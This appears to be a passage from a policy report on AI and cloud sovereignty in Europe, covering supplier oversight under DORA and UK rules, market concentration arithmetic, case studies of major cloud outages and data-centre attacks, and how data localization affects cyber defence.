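Suppose a German bank already runs its payment system on Amazon Web Services and wants to use a model there to assess loan applications. Before signing, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the contract would give another important function to a supplier that already runs some, as it would here. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a different cloud. It may still sign, because the EU's legislators decided against capping exposure to any one supplier, at least "at this stage", for fear of restricting business and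 freedom of contract.

For critical or important functions, the bank also needs an exit strategy, which is a documented and tested plan for moving the service to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working. This protects the bank only if the supplier is free to keep working, and Anthropic was not after the June order.

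### Oversight of the suppliers themselves

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, directly oversee the most important suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they collected the registers in which financial firms list their ICT contracts, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and gave those they judged critical a chance to object. On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19 critical suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

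The legal criteria follow the supervisors' scheme, with some detail on how to count the firms that share a supplier. The authorities look at how many customers the supplier has, their total assets and how many of them are systemically important banks. They also count reliance through subcontractors. If a bank's loan software sends each application to a model that another company runs, the bank counts as relying on that company too, provided the function is important.

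One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each listed supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier, issue recommendations, and impose penalty payments if the supplier refuses access. It can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but a supplier that disagrees has to explain why. If the explanation is poor, the overseer can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can require the supplier's financial customers to take extra measures.

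EU financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the Union only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For suppliers on the first list, that deadline passed in November 2026. Legislators required the subsidiary because penalties are hard to collect from a company with no presence in the Union.

One recital states that DORA "does not impose a data localisation obligation", since it doesn't require anyone to store or process data in the Union. Under the article on contracts, the contract must name the countries where the service runs and where the supplier stores and processes data. The supplier must give notice before changing them, but the article doesn't restrict the choice of country. DORA is therefore not quite a sovereign hosting requirement, though it gives supervisors a local company to penalise even if the data are stored in Virginia.

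That is probably not enough. Some of the companies on the list are EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. To inspect a data centre abroad, the lead overseer needs the supplier's consent, and that country's authorities must not object.

DORA also exempts a supplier from EU oversight if it works in only one member state and its financial clients are active only there, because the authorities regard its failure as a national problem. If a hosting rule pushed small regional banks from Microsoft to a purely national cloud, their new supplier would be outside EU oversight, and only their own government could decide to supervise it.

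Early data suggest that suppliers cause a large minority of incidents. The first annual DORA report attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party. Most failures therefore seem to start inside the bank, which is a reason to be careful about rules that give customers more of the work. But incident counts understate the risk from suppliers, because a failure in a bank's own systems usually affects only that bank, while a failure at Microsoft can affect hundreds.

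### Model developers, and the British version

The EU list doesn't include any dedicated model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Suppliers can apply for designation themselves, and the authorities must decide within six months. Supervision is a burden, but it may also help a developer sell to cautious banks.

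Britain has a similar system. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical suppliers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament then gave the Treasury the power to designate "critical third parties". The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

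Three of the four companies that the Treasury named are registered in Ireland or Luxembourg, so Britain evidently doesn't need a supplier to be British, let alone to keep its servers in Britain. In January a parliamentary committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July designations addressed the cloud part of that recommendation.

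The international guidance doesn't go further. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, lists 12 practices for financial firms. According to Orrick (2026), they include managing supply chain concentration and business continuity when a third party supplies the AI. FSB decisions are not legally binding.

These regimes may make the large suppliers more resilient and easier to leave, but they don't make them smaller. They are also better suited to faults than to foreign orders, because a supervisor can press Microsoft to improve its backup systems but can't stop the US government from sending it an order.

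### When a rule raises concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

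In a hypothetical market, five cloud firms have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, equivalent to about 4.4 equal firms. The firms with 30, 25 and 15% are foreign, so foreign firms hold 70% of the market, as in the Commission's figures. If a hosting rule excludes them and the two domestic firms split the business 70 to 30, the index rises to 4,900 + 900 = 5,800, or about 1.7 equal firms. The rule eliminates foreign dependence but more than doubles concentration.

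Few hosting rules cover a whole market, though. The Commission estimates that only about a tenth of public contracts would need CADA's levels 3 and 4. The table shows what happens if the rule covers a tenth of the spending in the invented market.

| | Firm A (foreign) | Firm B (foreign) | Firm C (domestic) | Firm D (foreign) | Firm E (domestic) | Foreign share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
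| Before the rule | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 70 | 2,250 |
| Covered contracts, after the rule | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 5,800 |
| Whole market, after the rule | 27 | 22.5 | 25 | 13.5 | 12 | 63 | 2,187 |

The rule slightly reduces concentration across the whole market (bottom row) because it moves business from the largest firm to smaller ones. Supporters could cite this as evidence that sovereignty rules diversify the cloud market. But the covered contracts, which governments judged most important, now depend more on a single firm. Before the rule, one firm's failure could take out at most 30% of them, whereas Firm C's failure would now take out 70%. A bank supervisor would worry more about the covered contracts because they are critical, share a supplier, and leave buyers with one alternative that may not have room for them.

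The result also depends on whether one measures a single country or the whole EU. If each of the 27 member states had one national host, all of equal size, every country's index would be 10,000, but the EU's would be only about 370. The failure of one host would be a disaster for its country but a minor problem for the EU. Europe as a whole would therefore benefit, as long as the 27 hosts didn't all run the same software.

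The European market is already fairly concentrated. If three companies hold 70% of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 3 × 23.3² ≈ 1,630, and higher if their shares are unequal or there is a sizeable fourth firm. (The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.) According to the European Commission, European providers' 15% share has been stagnant since 2022. This supports the Commission's case that Europe depends on a few foreign companies, but it also supports critics' concern about which providers would be left once a rule excludes those companies.

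Critics worry most about level 3. *Beyond the headlines*, a commentary on CADA by the lobbying consultancy FleishmanHillard, reports doubts that American hyperscalers could pass a level 3 audit while the CLOUD Act applies to them. It also describes the risk that Europe ends up with less cloud and AI capacity if the restrictions take effect before new supply arrives, and that cautious sectors, which probably need the technology most, would then adopt it more slowly. An association representing large American technology companies has called the proposal "progressive market shutdown", which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that most public contracts will stay at level 1.

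The argument about timing is stronger. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in the next five to seven years, but public bodies that had to change provider would get only 12 months. The proposal does include research programmes and, according to *The EU's proposed CADA* (Karniyevich and Fazlioglu, 2026), zones with faster building permits. Since CADA allows exceptions, a shortage would more likely lead to many exceptions than to a shutdown. But FleishmanHillard raises the possibility that procurement officials will start using the levels long before the law takes effect. That might cause a shortage before the exceptions are available.

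The Commission can also act on concentration directly, regardless of a provider's nationality. The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch clouds or combine several. In November 2025, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms. Two of them examine whether particular providers should count as gatekeepers, but the Commission hadn't designated any cloud service when it proposed CADA in June. It argues that the Data Act helps customers leave foreign clouds but doesn't build a stronger European cloud for them to move to. That is a fair point, although easier switching would probably also help European providers win customers.

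### What the host itself depends on

The index counts companies that sell hosting, regardless of whose technology they run on. Bleu and S3NS would count as new competitors to Microsoft and Google, even though they run those companies' software. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys the flagship "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that the products increase local control over computing and data but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on these companies. Smaller companies around the world also sell sovereign AI, and most of them build on foreign technology.

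Frontier models come from a handful of developers, and a hosting rule doesn't add more. Ten national clouds that all serve the same American model depend on one company for every new version and fix. A hyperscaler may reduce dependence on any one developer more than a small national host does, because it usually sells models from several developers through one interface. A customer who loses one model can then try another without moving any data, but still depends on the hyperscaler.

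The software that serves the models is less of a worry because much of it is open source, so a host can keep running its copy whatever happens to its developers. But developers write most of it for Nvidia's chips first, using Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, and moving to another company's chips can take months of work. Nvidia also offers governments its model-building framework, NeMo, and a family of open-weight models, Nemotron.

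Chips are probably the most concentrated layer. Nvidia dominates the design of AI accelerators, and Meinhardt and colleagues count 25 countries where it has led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI. Its local partner is often the national telecoms operator, such as Ooredoo in Qatar. Governments that want independence from American clouds have become a large market for this American company, with sovereign AI reportedly bringing in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. Buying its chips also exposes them to American export controls, which seriously delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

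FleishmanHillard mentions an argument that no provider can reach CADA's level 4 without full control of its chips. CADA doesn't require that control, but a level 4 cloud would still depend on foreign chips. This dependence would cause problems more slowly than most. A cloud login system can lock out a hospital in minutes, but chips already installed generally keep working after an embargo, so the host would have trouble only as demand grew or parts wore out.

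Excluding the hyperscalers could even increase dependence on Nvidia. The hyperscalers are developing competing accelerators, but Google and Amazon use theirs mostly in their own data centres. A European host would probably have to buy from Nvidia or a smaller rival such as AMD, so a ministry that moves from Google's cloud to a European one might lose an alternative to Nvidia.

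## What do cloud failures show about local and distributed hosting?

Most outages have more ordinary causes than the government order that stopped Fable 5. Large cloud companies usually publish reviews of these outages, and the reviews are probably the best evidence on whether a service is safer hosted in one country or across many.

Large cloud providers group their data centres into regions, such as Frankfurt or London, and divide each region into several zones with separate buildings and power. A service running in two zones should survive a fire in one of them, and running it in two regions should protect it from the failure of a whole region. Either setup fails if both locations depend on something that breaks.

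### Three failures that spread

Before Google's cloud answers a request, a program called Service Control checks the customer's permissions and quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to it, one region at a time, so that engineers could catch a fault before it spread. But the code ran only for one kind of quota rule, which didn't come up during the rollout. On 12 June a rule with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks and crashed worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's review of the failure. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In Iowa, though, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.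 Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page had failed too.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, also lost many of its services for 2 hours and 28 minutes that day, including login tools and Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. Cloudflare (2025) explained that part of the storage system behind these services ran on a third-party cloud that had failed, evidently Google's. A company using Cloudflare as its backup for Google would have lost both. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (Robinson and Trautmann) describes how Cloudflare then rebuilt the storage system.

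The second failure began on the night of 19 October 2025 in AWS's us-east-1 region in Northern Virginia. Many AWS services there rely on the DynamoDB database and look up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program writes plans for these addresses and three copies of a second program install them. One copy ran unusually slowly and installed an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans at the time, then deleted the one just installed. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

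AWS restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost track of the physical servers, and when it tried to register them all again, it fell further behind. AWS had no established procedure for this. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers who tried to start new ones got "insufficient capacity" errors even though the servers were intact.

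Most of the disruption was in Virginia. But customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries with certain logins in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift relied on a login system in Virginia in every region. Some customers also had trouble signing in to manage their services in other regions. Parametrix, a cloud monitoring and insurance company, estimated that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

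The third failure started outside the cloud, in security software that CrowdStrike installs on its customers' own computers and frequently updates with descriptions of new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to one type of update that could refer to 21 pieces of information, when the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates and tests accepted any value for the 21st, so nobody noticed the mismatch. On 19 July 2024 an update required a specific value there for the first time. The software read past the end of its list, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed.

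CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts that at less than 1% of Windows machines. Withdrawing the update didn't fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one by one. About 99% of CrowdStrike's installations were back online ten days later.

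Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports another Parametrix estimate. The estimate covers only the 500 largest American companies but is about ten times Parametrix's figure for the AWS outage. The ratio is rough because the two estimates cover different groups of companies. Still, it makes sense that a short fault that leaves millions of machines needing manual repair costs more than a long one that engineers can fix centrally.

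### Would a separate sovereign region have escaped?

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg after the October outage, has its own login and billing systems. AWS designed it to keep running if its links outside the EU fail, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. The table gives estimates of how a site like this would have fared in the three failures, compared with an ordinary European region and a disconnected site.

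| Failure | Ordinary European region | Separate sovereign region | Disconnected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Failed | Escaped only if the faulty quota rule didn't reach it | Escaped |
| AWS, October 2025 | Kept running, with some login trouble | Escaped | Escaped |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows machines with the software crashed | Windows machines with the software crashed | Escaped |

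Separation would probably have worked best against the AWS failure. A sovereign region may well run the same address software with the same hidden defect, and AWS switched that software off worldwide after the outage. But triggering the defect took a coincidence of timing that is unlikely to happen in two regions on the same night.

A particular input triggered Google's defect, and every region received that input within seconds. A partner cloud that runs Google's software under licence could have had the faulty code for two weeks without any trouble. It would have crashed on 12 June if it received Google's quota rules automatically, but stayed up if its staff installed them by hand a day later. The speed at which outside changes arrive therefore matters more than who wrote the software.

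Location and ownership made no difference to the CrowdStrike failure. A French-owned data centre in Lyon with French staff would have lost every Windows machine that received the update. The software's Linux and macOS versions did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. AI servers mostly run Linux, so a model host would probably have lost its office computers but kept its model servers. A customer who waited a day before installing such updates would have avoided the failure. CrowdStrike now releases them in stages and lets customers choose when to take them, though waiting delays protection against new attacks.

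### When everything is in one building

South Korea's government kept many of its systems in its own data centre in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service. On 26 September 2025, contractors there were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries away from the servers as a precaution when a battery pack overheated and started a fire, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat.

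Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 4.3% of the servers had a live standby elsewhere that could take over immediately. Some others had only copies of their data at another site. A copy keeps the data safe, but somebody still has to find machines, install the software and load the data before citizens can use the service. Asia Business Daily reported that 110 of the 647 systems were running again after a week. By 23 October, officials had raised the total to 709 services, and 450 were running again, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

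G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents, was the only one of the 96 destroyed systems without a backup, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. About 191,000 officials at 74 agencies lost the files saved there. The official explanation, which Asia Business Daily also reports, is that the system's large capacity and low performance made an external backup impossible. But G-Drive held 858 terabytes, which would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, so the real obstacle was probably the design or the budget.

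The Daejeon data centre would have scored very well on a sovereignty test, because the state controlled the building and the data. The loss happened because the government had not paid for enough live copies. Localization didn't cause it, since South Korea has plenty of room for a second site.

OVHcloud, the French cloud company, had a similar disaster in Strasbourg on 10 March 2021. A fire that began among the power equipment destroyed one of the site's four data centres and damaged another, and the company shut down the rest. Millions of websites went offline. French investigators later pointed to the lack of an automatic extinguishing system. Some customers lost both their data and their backups because OVHcloud had kept them on the same site, and in 2023 a commercial court in Lille found it liable to one of them. Customers with copies at its other data centres could start again there.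 Several of those centres were in France or elsewhere in Europe, so a European location rule would have allowed such copies.

### War

A rule that keeps hosting inside the country is more dangerous when the country is small or at war. Before 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and ministries began moving their data to foreign clouds. Microsoft, which helped them, reported that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Amazon, which helped the country's largest bank, PrivatBank, move its operations abroad, reported that the move took under 45 days. Both companies had an interest in telling the story, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

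Data centres in the Gulf faced the same danger in March 2026. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 2 March it acknowledged that drones had directly struck two of its facilities there and that another drone had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire suppression systems damaged them further.

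The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirati region at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had followed the standard advice to spread their services over several zones lost them anyway. Using several zones protects against accidents, which rarely happen in two buildings on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit both. A second disruption followed in Bahrain later that month, again after drone activity nearby, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

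AWS told its customers to leave the region. EnterpriseAM, a news publisher, recovered its website by moving to an AWS region in another jurisdiction and restoring missing data by hand from its local systems. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat also recovered within days. On 30 April, AWS still expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

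Banks also faced data localization rules. Gulf countries have generally relaxed these rules, but Clifford Chance's *Doing business in the Middle East* (2025) lists the Emirati central bank's 2021 standards among those that remain. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that after the attacks the central bank issued short-term certificates that let banks move some data to foreign data centres. No other Gulf regulator had taken a similar step by then.

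Ukraine changed its rule a week before the attack, while the UAE relaxed its rule after one. The timing matters because large amounts of data take a long time to copy. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a store the size of G-Drive takes about eight days, and nobody can copy data from a building that has lost power. Emergency exemptions therefore help much less than permission to keep a foreign copy in peacetime. Some governments already keep such copies in "data embassies", sites abroad that remain under their own legal control.

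American ownership may have made the buildings a more attractive target for Iran, in which case a locally owned data centre would have been safer. But a local owner would also have had fewer places to send its customers after an attack.

### Copies under one account

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members, ran its systems on Google Cloud with duplicates in two places. When Google's staff set up the service in 2023, they left one setting blank, so the system gave the account a one-year term. In May 2024 the term ran out and an automatic process deleted the fund's private cloud, including the duplicates. Members could not see their accounts for about a week.

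UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement that backups with another provider had limited the loss. Google later added that backups in its own storage service had also survived and helped with the recovery. Either way, the fund recovered because the deletion couldn't reach every copy. Storing the duplicates in different countries would not have helped if they all belonged to the same account.

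### The arithmetic of shared causes

Reliability engineers can describe what went wrong for UniSuper and the Emirati customers with a simple calculation. Suppose two sites are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

If a tenth of each site's failures come from causes that hit both, such as a bad update, those shared causes alone take down both sites 0.1% of the time. Each site is also down 0.9% of the time for its own reasons, and those failures overlap 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.008% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, roughly eleven times the figure for independent sites. In general, if p is the probability that one site is down and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that both are down is about βp + ((1 − β)p)².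 The next table gives the expected time per year when every site is down at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One site | Two sites | Three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 hours | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 88 hours | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 88 hours | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 88 hours | 44 hours | 44 hours |

A second site greatly improves reliability unless shared causes dominate. If shared causes account for 10% of failures, a single national site would have to be about nine times as reliable as each of two sites to match the pair. That is a serious problem for any rule that restricts a service to one site. At the same 10% share, a third site adds almost nothing, and the money would do more good reducing that share, for example by paying for a different vendor's software at the second site.

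Nobody publishes good estimates of this share for clouds, and it varies with the threat. It may be small for fires if the sites are in different cities. It was close to 100% for the order against Fable 5, because every cloud that sold the model lost access to it.

Duplicated equipment can also fail from a shared cause. On 20 October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London. The site had two power feeds, but staff had disconnected the second for repairs. Two controllers should have started the generators, but both ran identical logic and read the voltage on the disconnected feed, so neither detected that the building had lost power. The batteries lasted about five minutes. Google Cloud (2026) also reports in its incident log that Apigee X, a service designed to survive the loss of a zone, failed because a scheduling mistake had put two of its three database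 copies in the zone without power.

### What carries over to AI models

Running a model creates very little data that needs a backup. The weights don't change when the model answers a question, and a one-terabyte copy takes about 13 minutes to send over the same 10-gigabit connection. If the hospital in Lyon lost its model server, it would lose the conversations in progress, but staff could ask their questions again. Some data does need the backups that G-Drive lacked, such as logs, the documents the model searches, and any version of the model fine-tuned on the hospital's own letters.

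On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off the network. The chips were undamaged, but the company had no tool for quickly reconnecting them. OpenAI reported that error rates reached about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for its API. The worst disruption lasted from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. Paris time, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. A ministry running an open-weight model on its own servers with the same automatic updates could have had the same trouble, with fewer engineers to fix it.

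After the London power cut, services moved to the region's two other zones and used up their spare capacity, so some customers' attempts to switch failed. An earlier version of Google Cloud's review lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, among the affected products. Google found no impact outside the London region, so a customer free to use Frankfurt could have moved there, but one whose rules required London had to wait for up to six hours.

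Distance is a small obstacle to running a model in another region. A request from Paris to Virginia and back spends about a tenth of a second in transit, while a model often needs several seconds to write its answer. In most cases, only the hosting rule or a shortage of chips at the other end would prevent the switch.

Sharing also reduces the number of spare chips needed. Suppose ten countries each need 100 servers to handle their requests, and each wants to survive the loss of one site. A country with two sites must put 100 servers in each, so the ten countries need 2,000 in total. If they pool their demand over ten sites, any nine must be able to handle the full load, which takes about 111 servers per site, or 1,110 in total. Hosting separately therefore takes 890 more servers, or about 7,100 more chips at eight per server. Pooling across time zones saves more, because chips in California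 may be idle when those in Paris are busy at noon.

This calculation favours hyperscalers, but it doesn't count against every sovereignty rule. CADA ties services to the Union, not to a single member state, so ten European countries could share a pool and still comply. A single cause could still disrupt the whole pool. Ten national hosts running different software would be wasteful, but they would be less likely to fail together.

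A shared safeguard can make several models fail at once. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of the safety filter for its Gemini models. Some requests then overloaded the filter, and customers in US regions and on Google's global endpoint got errors for nearly two hours. Switching to another Gemini model didn't help because they all used the same filter. Google listed no European regions as affected in its log, so customers using European endpoints seem to have avoided the errors.

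After its June 2025 outage, Google promised to make quota checks "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. That is sensible for quotas, because the worst result is some unpaid use. A safety filter that failed open would let through requests for help with building malware, so a developer may reasonably prefer an outage. A local host has to make the same choice, and a ministry whose staff need the model during an emergency might prefer to let requests through.

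For many users the cheapest protection is a smaller model that needs far fewer chips. The hospital could probably manage for a day with an open-weight model on a single machine, provided someone had checked beforehand that its summaries included patients' allergies.

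## Does keeping data inside a country weaken its cyber defence?

An intruder on a hospital's network tries to go unnoticed, so is harder to detect than a fire or a crashed login system. The hospital depends on people who can recognise unusual activity in its logs. Critics of data localization say these people are scarce and work best when they can compare logs from many countries. They argue that if logs must stay in the country, fewer experts can examine them, and those who can will have less data to compare.

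*The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) makes the fullest case that keeping data inside a country weakens its cyber defence. It examines how hard localization affects an organisation's ability to detect, stop and recover from attacks. It leaves out government surveillance, so it doesn't cover the benefit that supporters of localization value most.

### What defenders would lose

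A company that operates in Europe and the United States might run its security team from Boston. If European law forbids the export of personal data, the team can no longer inspect European accounts. The company could move the team to Europe, since American data may still flow there. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call this one-way flow the "black hole effect". The move solves the problem, at some cost, but if the company also operates in India and India adopts a similar rule, no office may legally see the whole network.

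Most organisations also buy protection from outside suppliers, in a world market that Swire and Kennedy-Mayo put at roughly $300 billion a year. Firms that detect intrusions or investigate breaches often need nearly the same access as a client's own administrators, so a ban on exporting data limits which firms can help. A small specialist may decide that a small country isn't worth a local office, and even a large supplier may keep its best investigators in one or two cities. Those investigators could travel to the country in a crisis, but they couldn't take the evidence back with them. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo expect attackers to prefer targets in countries with such bans.

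Defenders also warn one another for free, through national response teams and industry groups. In Europe, much of what they share can count as personal data, including the IP addresses that attacks come from. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, still lets national response teams share personal data with counterparts outside the EU if they follow data protection rules. But Columbia SIPA (2023), a student report for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, covered 12 countries and the EU and found no localization law that explicitly provides for sharing threat information. Without such a provision, a cautious lawyer may hold back a warning that legislators would have allowed.

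The hospital in Lyon would lose less than a multinational because all its staff are in France, so it has no foreign logs to compare with its own. It would still lose some outside specialists. Even CADA's upper levels would let it use experts from 27 countries, so they would restrict it much less than a purely national rule.

### One stolen password in three countries

Suppose an engineering firm has offices in Lyon, Pune and Boston, and a thief has a Lyon accountant's password. One morning, the firm's three logs record the following.

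| Time in Lyon | Country of the log | Event | How it looks locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | France | The accountant logs in at her desk | A normal start to the day |
| 09:31 | India | Her account opens a file server from an address in Mumbai | A visiting colleague, working at lunchtime |
| 09:50 | United States | Her account downloads 4 gigabytes of drawings | Odd at 3:50 a.m., but automatic jobs run at night |

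None of the three local teams has much reason to act, but anyone who combines their logs can see that the accountant would have had to travel nearly 7,000 km in 29 minutes. An automatic rule needs only the account, the time and the place to flag this. If France and India both forbid the export of logs, nobody is allowed to run that rule across the whole company.

The firm could partly get around this. Each office could replace account names with codes, calculated the same way everywhere, and export only the code, time and city of each login. A central system could then match the codes without learning the accountant's name. Regulators might still treat the codes as personal data, because the firm can work out who they stand for. A second login step, such as a passcode on her phone, would probably have stopped the thief in all three countries without any shared log.

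### Where "13 of 14" comes from

ISO 27002 is an international catalogue of good security practice. Its 2013 edition groups 114 measures into 14 chapters. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo considered whether each chapter, which they call a control, would become harder to follow if personal data couldn't leave the country. They used the EU's broad definition of personal data, which includes usernames, device identifiers and records of what each account did.

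Swire and Kennedy-Mayo found that data localization would undermine 13 of the 14 chapters of ISO 27002, an international security standard. The exception was physical security, since locks and fire doors are local anyway. The chapter on access, for example, expects the owner of a system to review regularly who may use it, but a manager abroad couldn't see the names. The chapter on operations covers backups, and a hard localization rule forbids a backup site abroad. Ukraine lifted such a rule for its ministries only a week before Russia's 2022 invasion. Localization would also prevent an independent auditor from examining the whole network from one place.

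Some of the 13 are much more convincing than others. Encryption, for example, doesn't normally require anyone to export personal data. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo argue that a company would have to prove it had exported nothing illegally, and would therefore need to log the content of messages, which end-to-end encryption prevents. That could happen if regulators enforced the rule strictly. The encryption chapter still counts as much in the tally as the one on backups.

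The fraction also depends on how the catalogue is divided. The 2022 edition of ISO 27002 reorganised its controls into four themes, one of which is physical security, so the same method would presumably now give three of four. Neither figure measures the severity of the harm, which could be anything from an hour of paperwork to a serious breach.

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo write that their evidence of harm to cyber defence doesn't rule out benefits from localization, and they don't assess whether any existing law forbids a particular transfer. They also suggest that governments could write exceptions, for instance to let local staff pass a crisis on to foreign experts. Their other main evidence is roughly 200 comments sent to European regulators in late 2020, about a quarter of which raised localization. They acknowledge that the comments are not a random sample, and many came from trade associations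 and technology companies. The comments also predate the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, which lets companies send personal data to American firms that sign up to it.

### Following the attackers

*Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) approaches the problem from the attackers' side, using ATT&CK, a catalogue of real intrusions maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK divides an attack into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving to other machines and stealing data, and lists the techniques that attackers have used for each.

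They single out three kinds of defensive work. The first is threat hunting, in which analysts assume an intruder is already inside and search for traces, often usernames, file names and IP addresses. The second is detecting privilege escalation, where an intruder starts with one ordinary account and works up to more powerful ones. The signs include one account logged in to several systems at once, as in the Lyon example. The third is penetration testing, in which a company hires hackers to break in. If the testers may not follow a trail from the French office to the Indian one, they will miss routes that a criminal would take.

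In the draft they circulated before publication, Swire and colleagues (2023) also assessed all 14 tactics. They judged that defence would suffer without personal data against 13 of them, all except "execution", when the attacker runs malicious code. The match with the ISO figure seems to be a coincidence.

The draft also contains a small model, the only attempt in either paper to put a size on the harm. An attacker has a list of 100 million internet addresses and probes one a minute for a flaw that nobody else knows about. A security company protects 100,000 of them and recognises the attack as soon as the attacker touches one. Each probe therefore has a 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, and the chance that the company has noticed after n probes is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This reaches 80% after roughly 1,600 probes, or 27 hours. If localization splits the company's network into two halves that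 can't communicate, each half protects only 50,000 addresses, and Swire and colleagues give 55 hours for the same 80%. (Their formula gives just under 54.)

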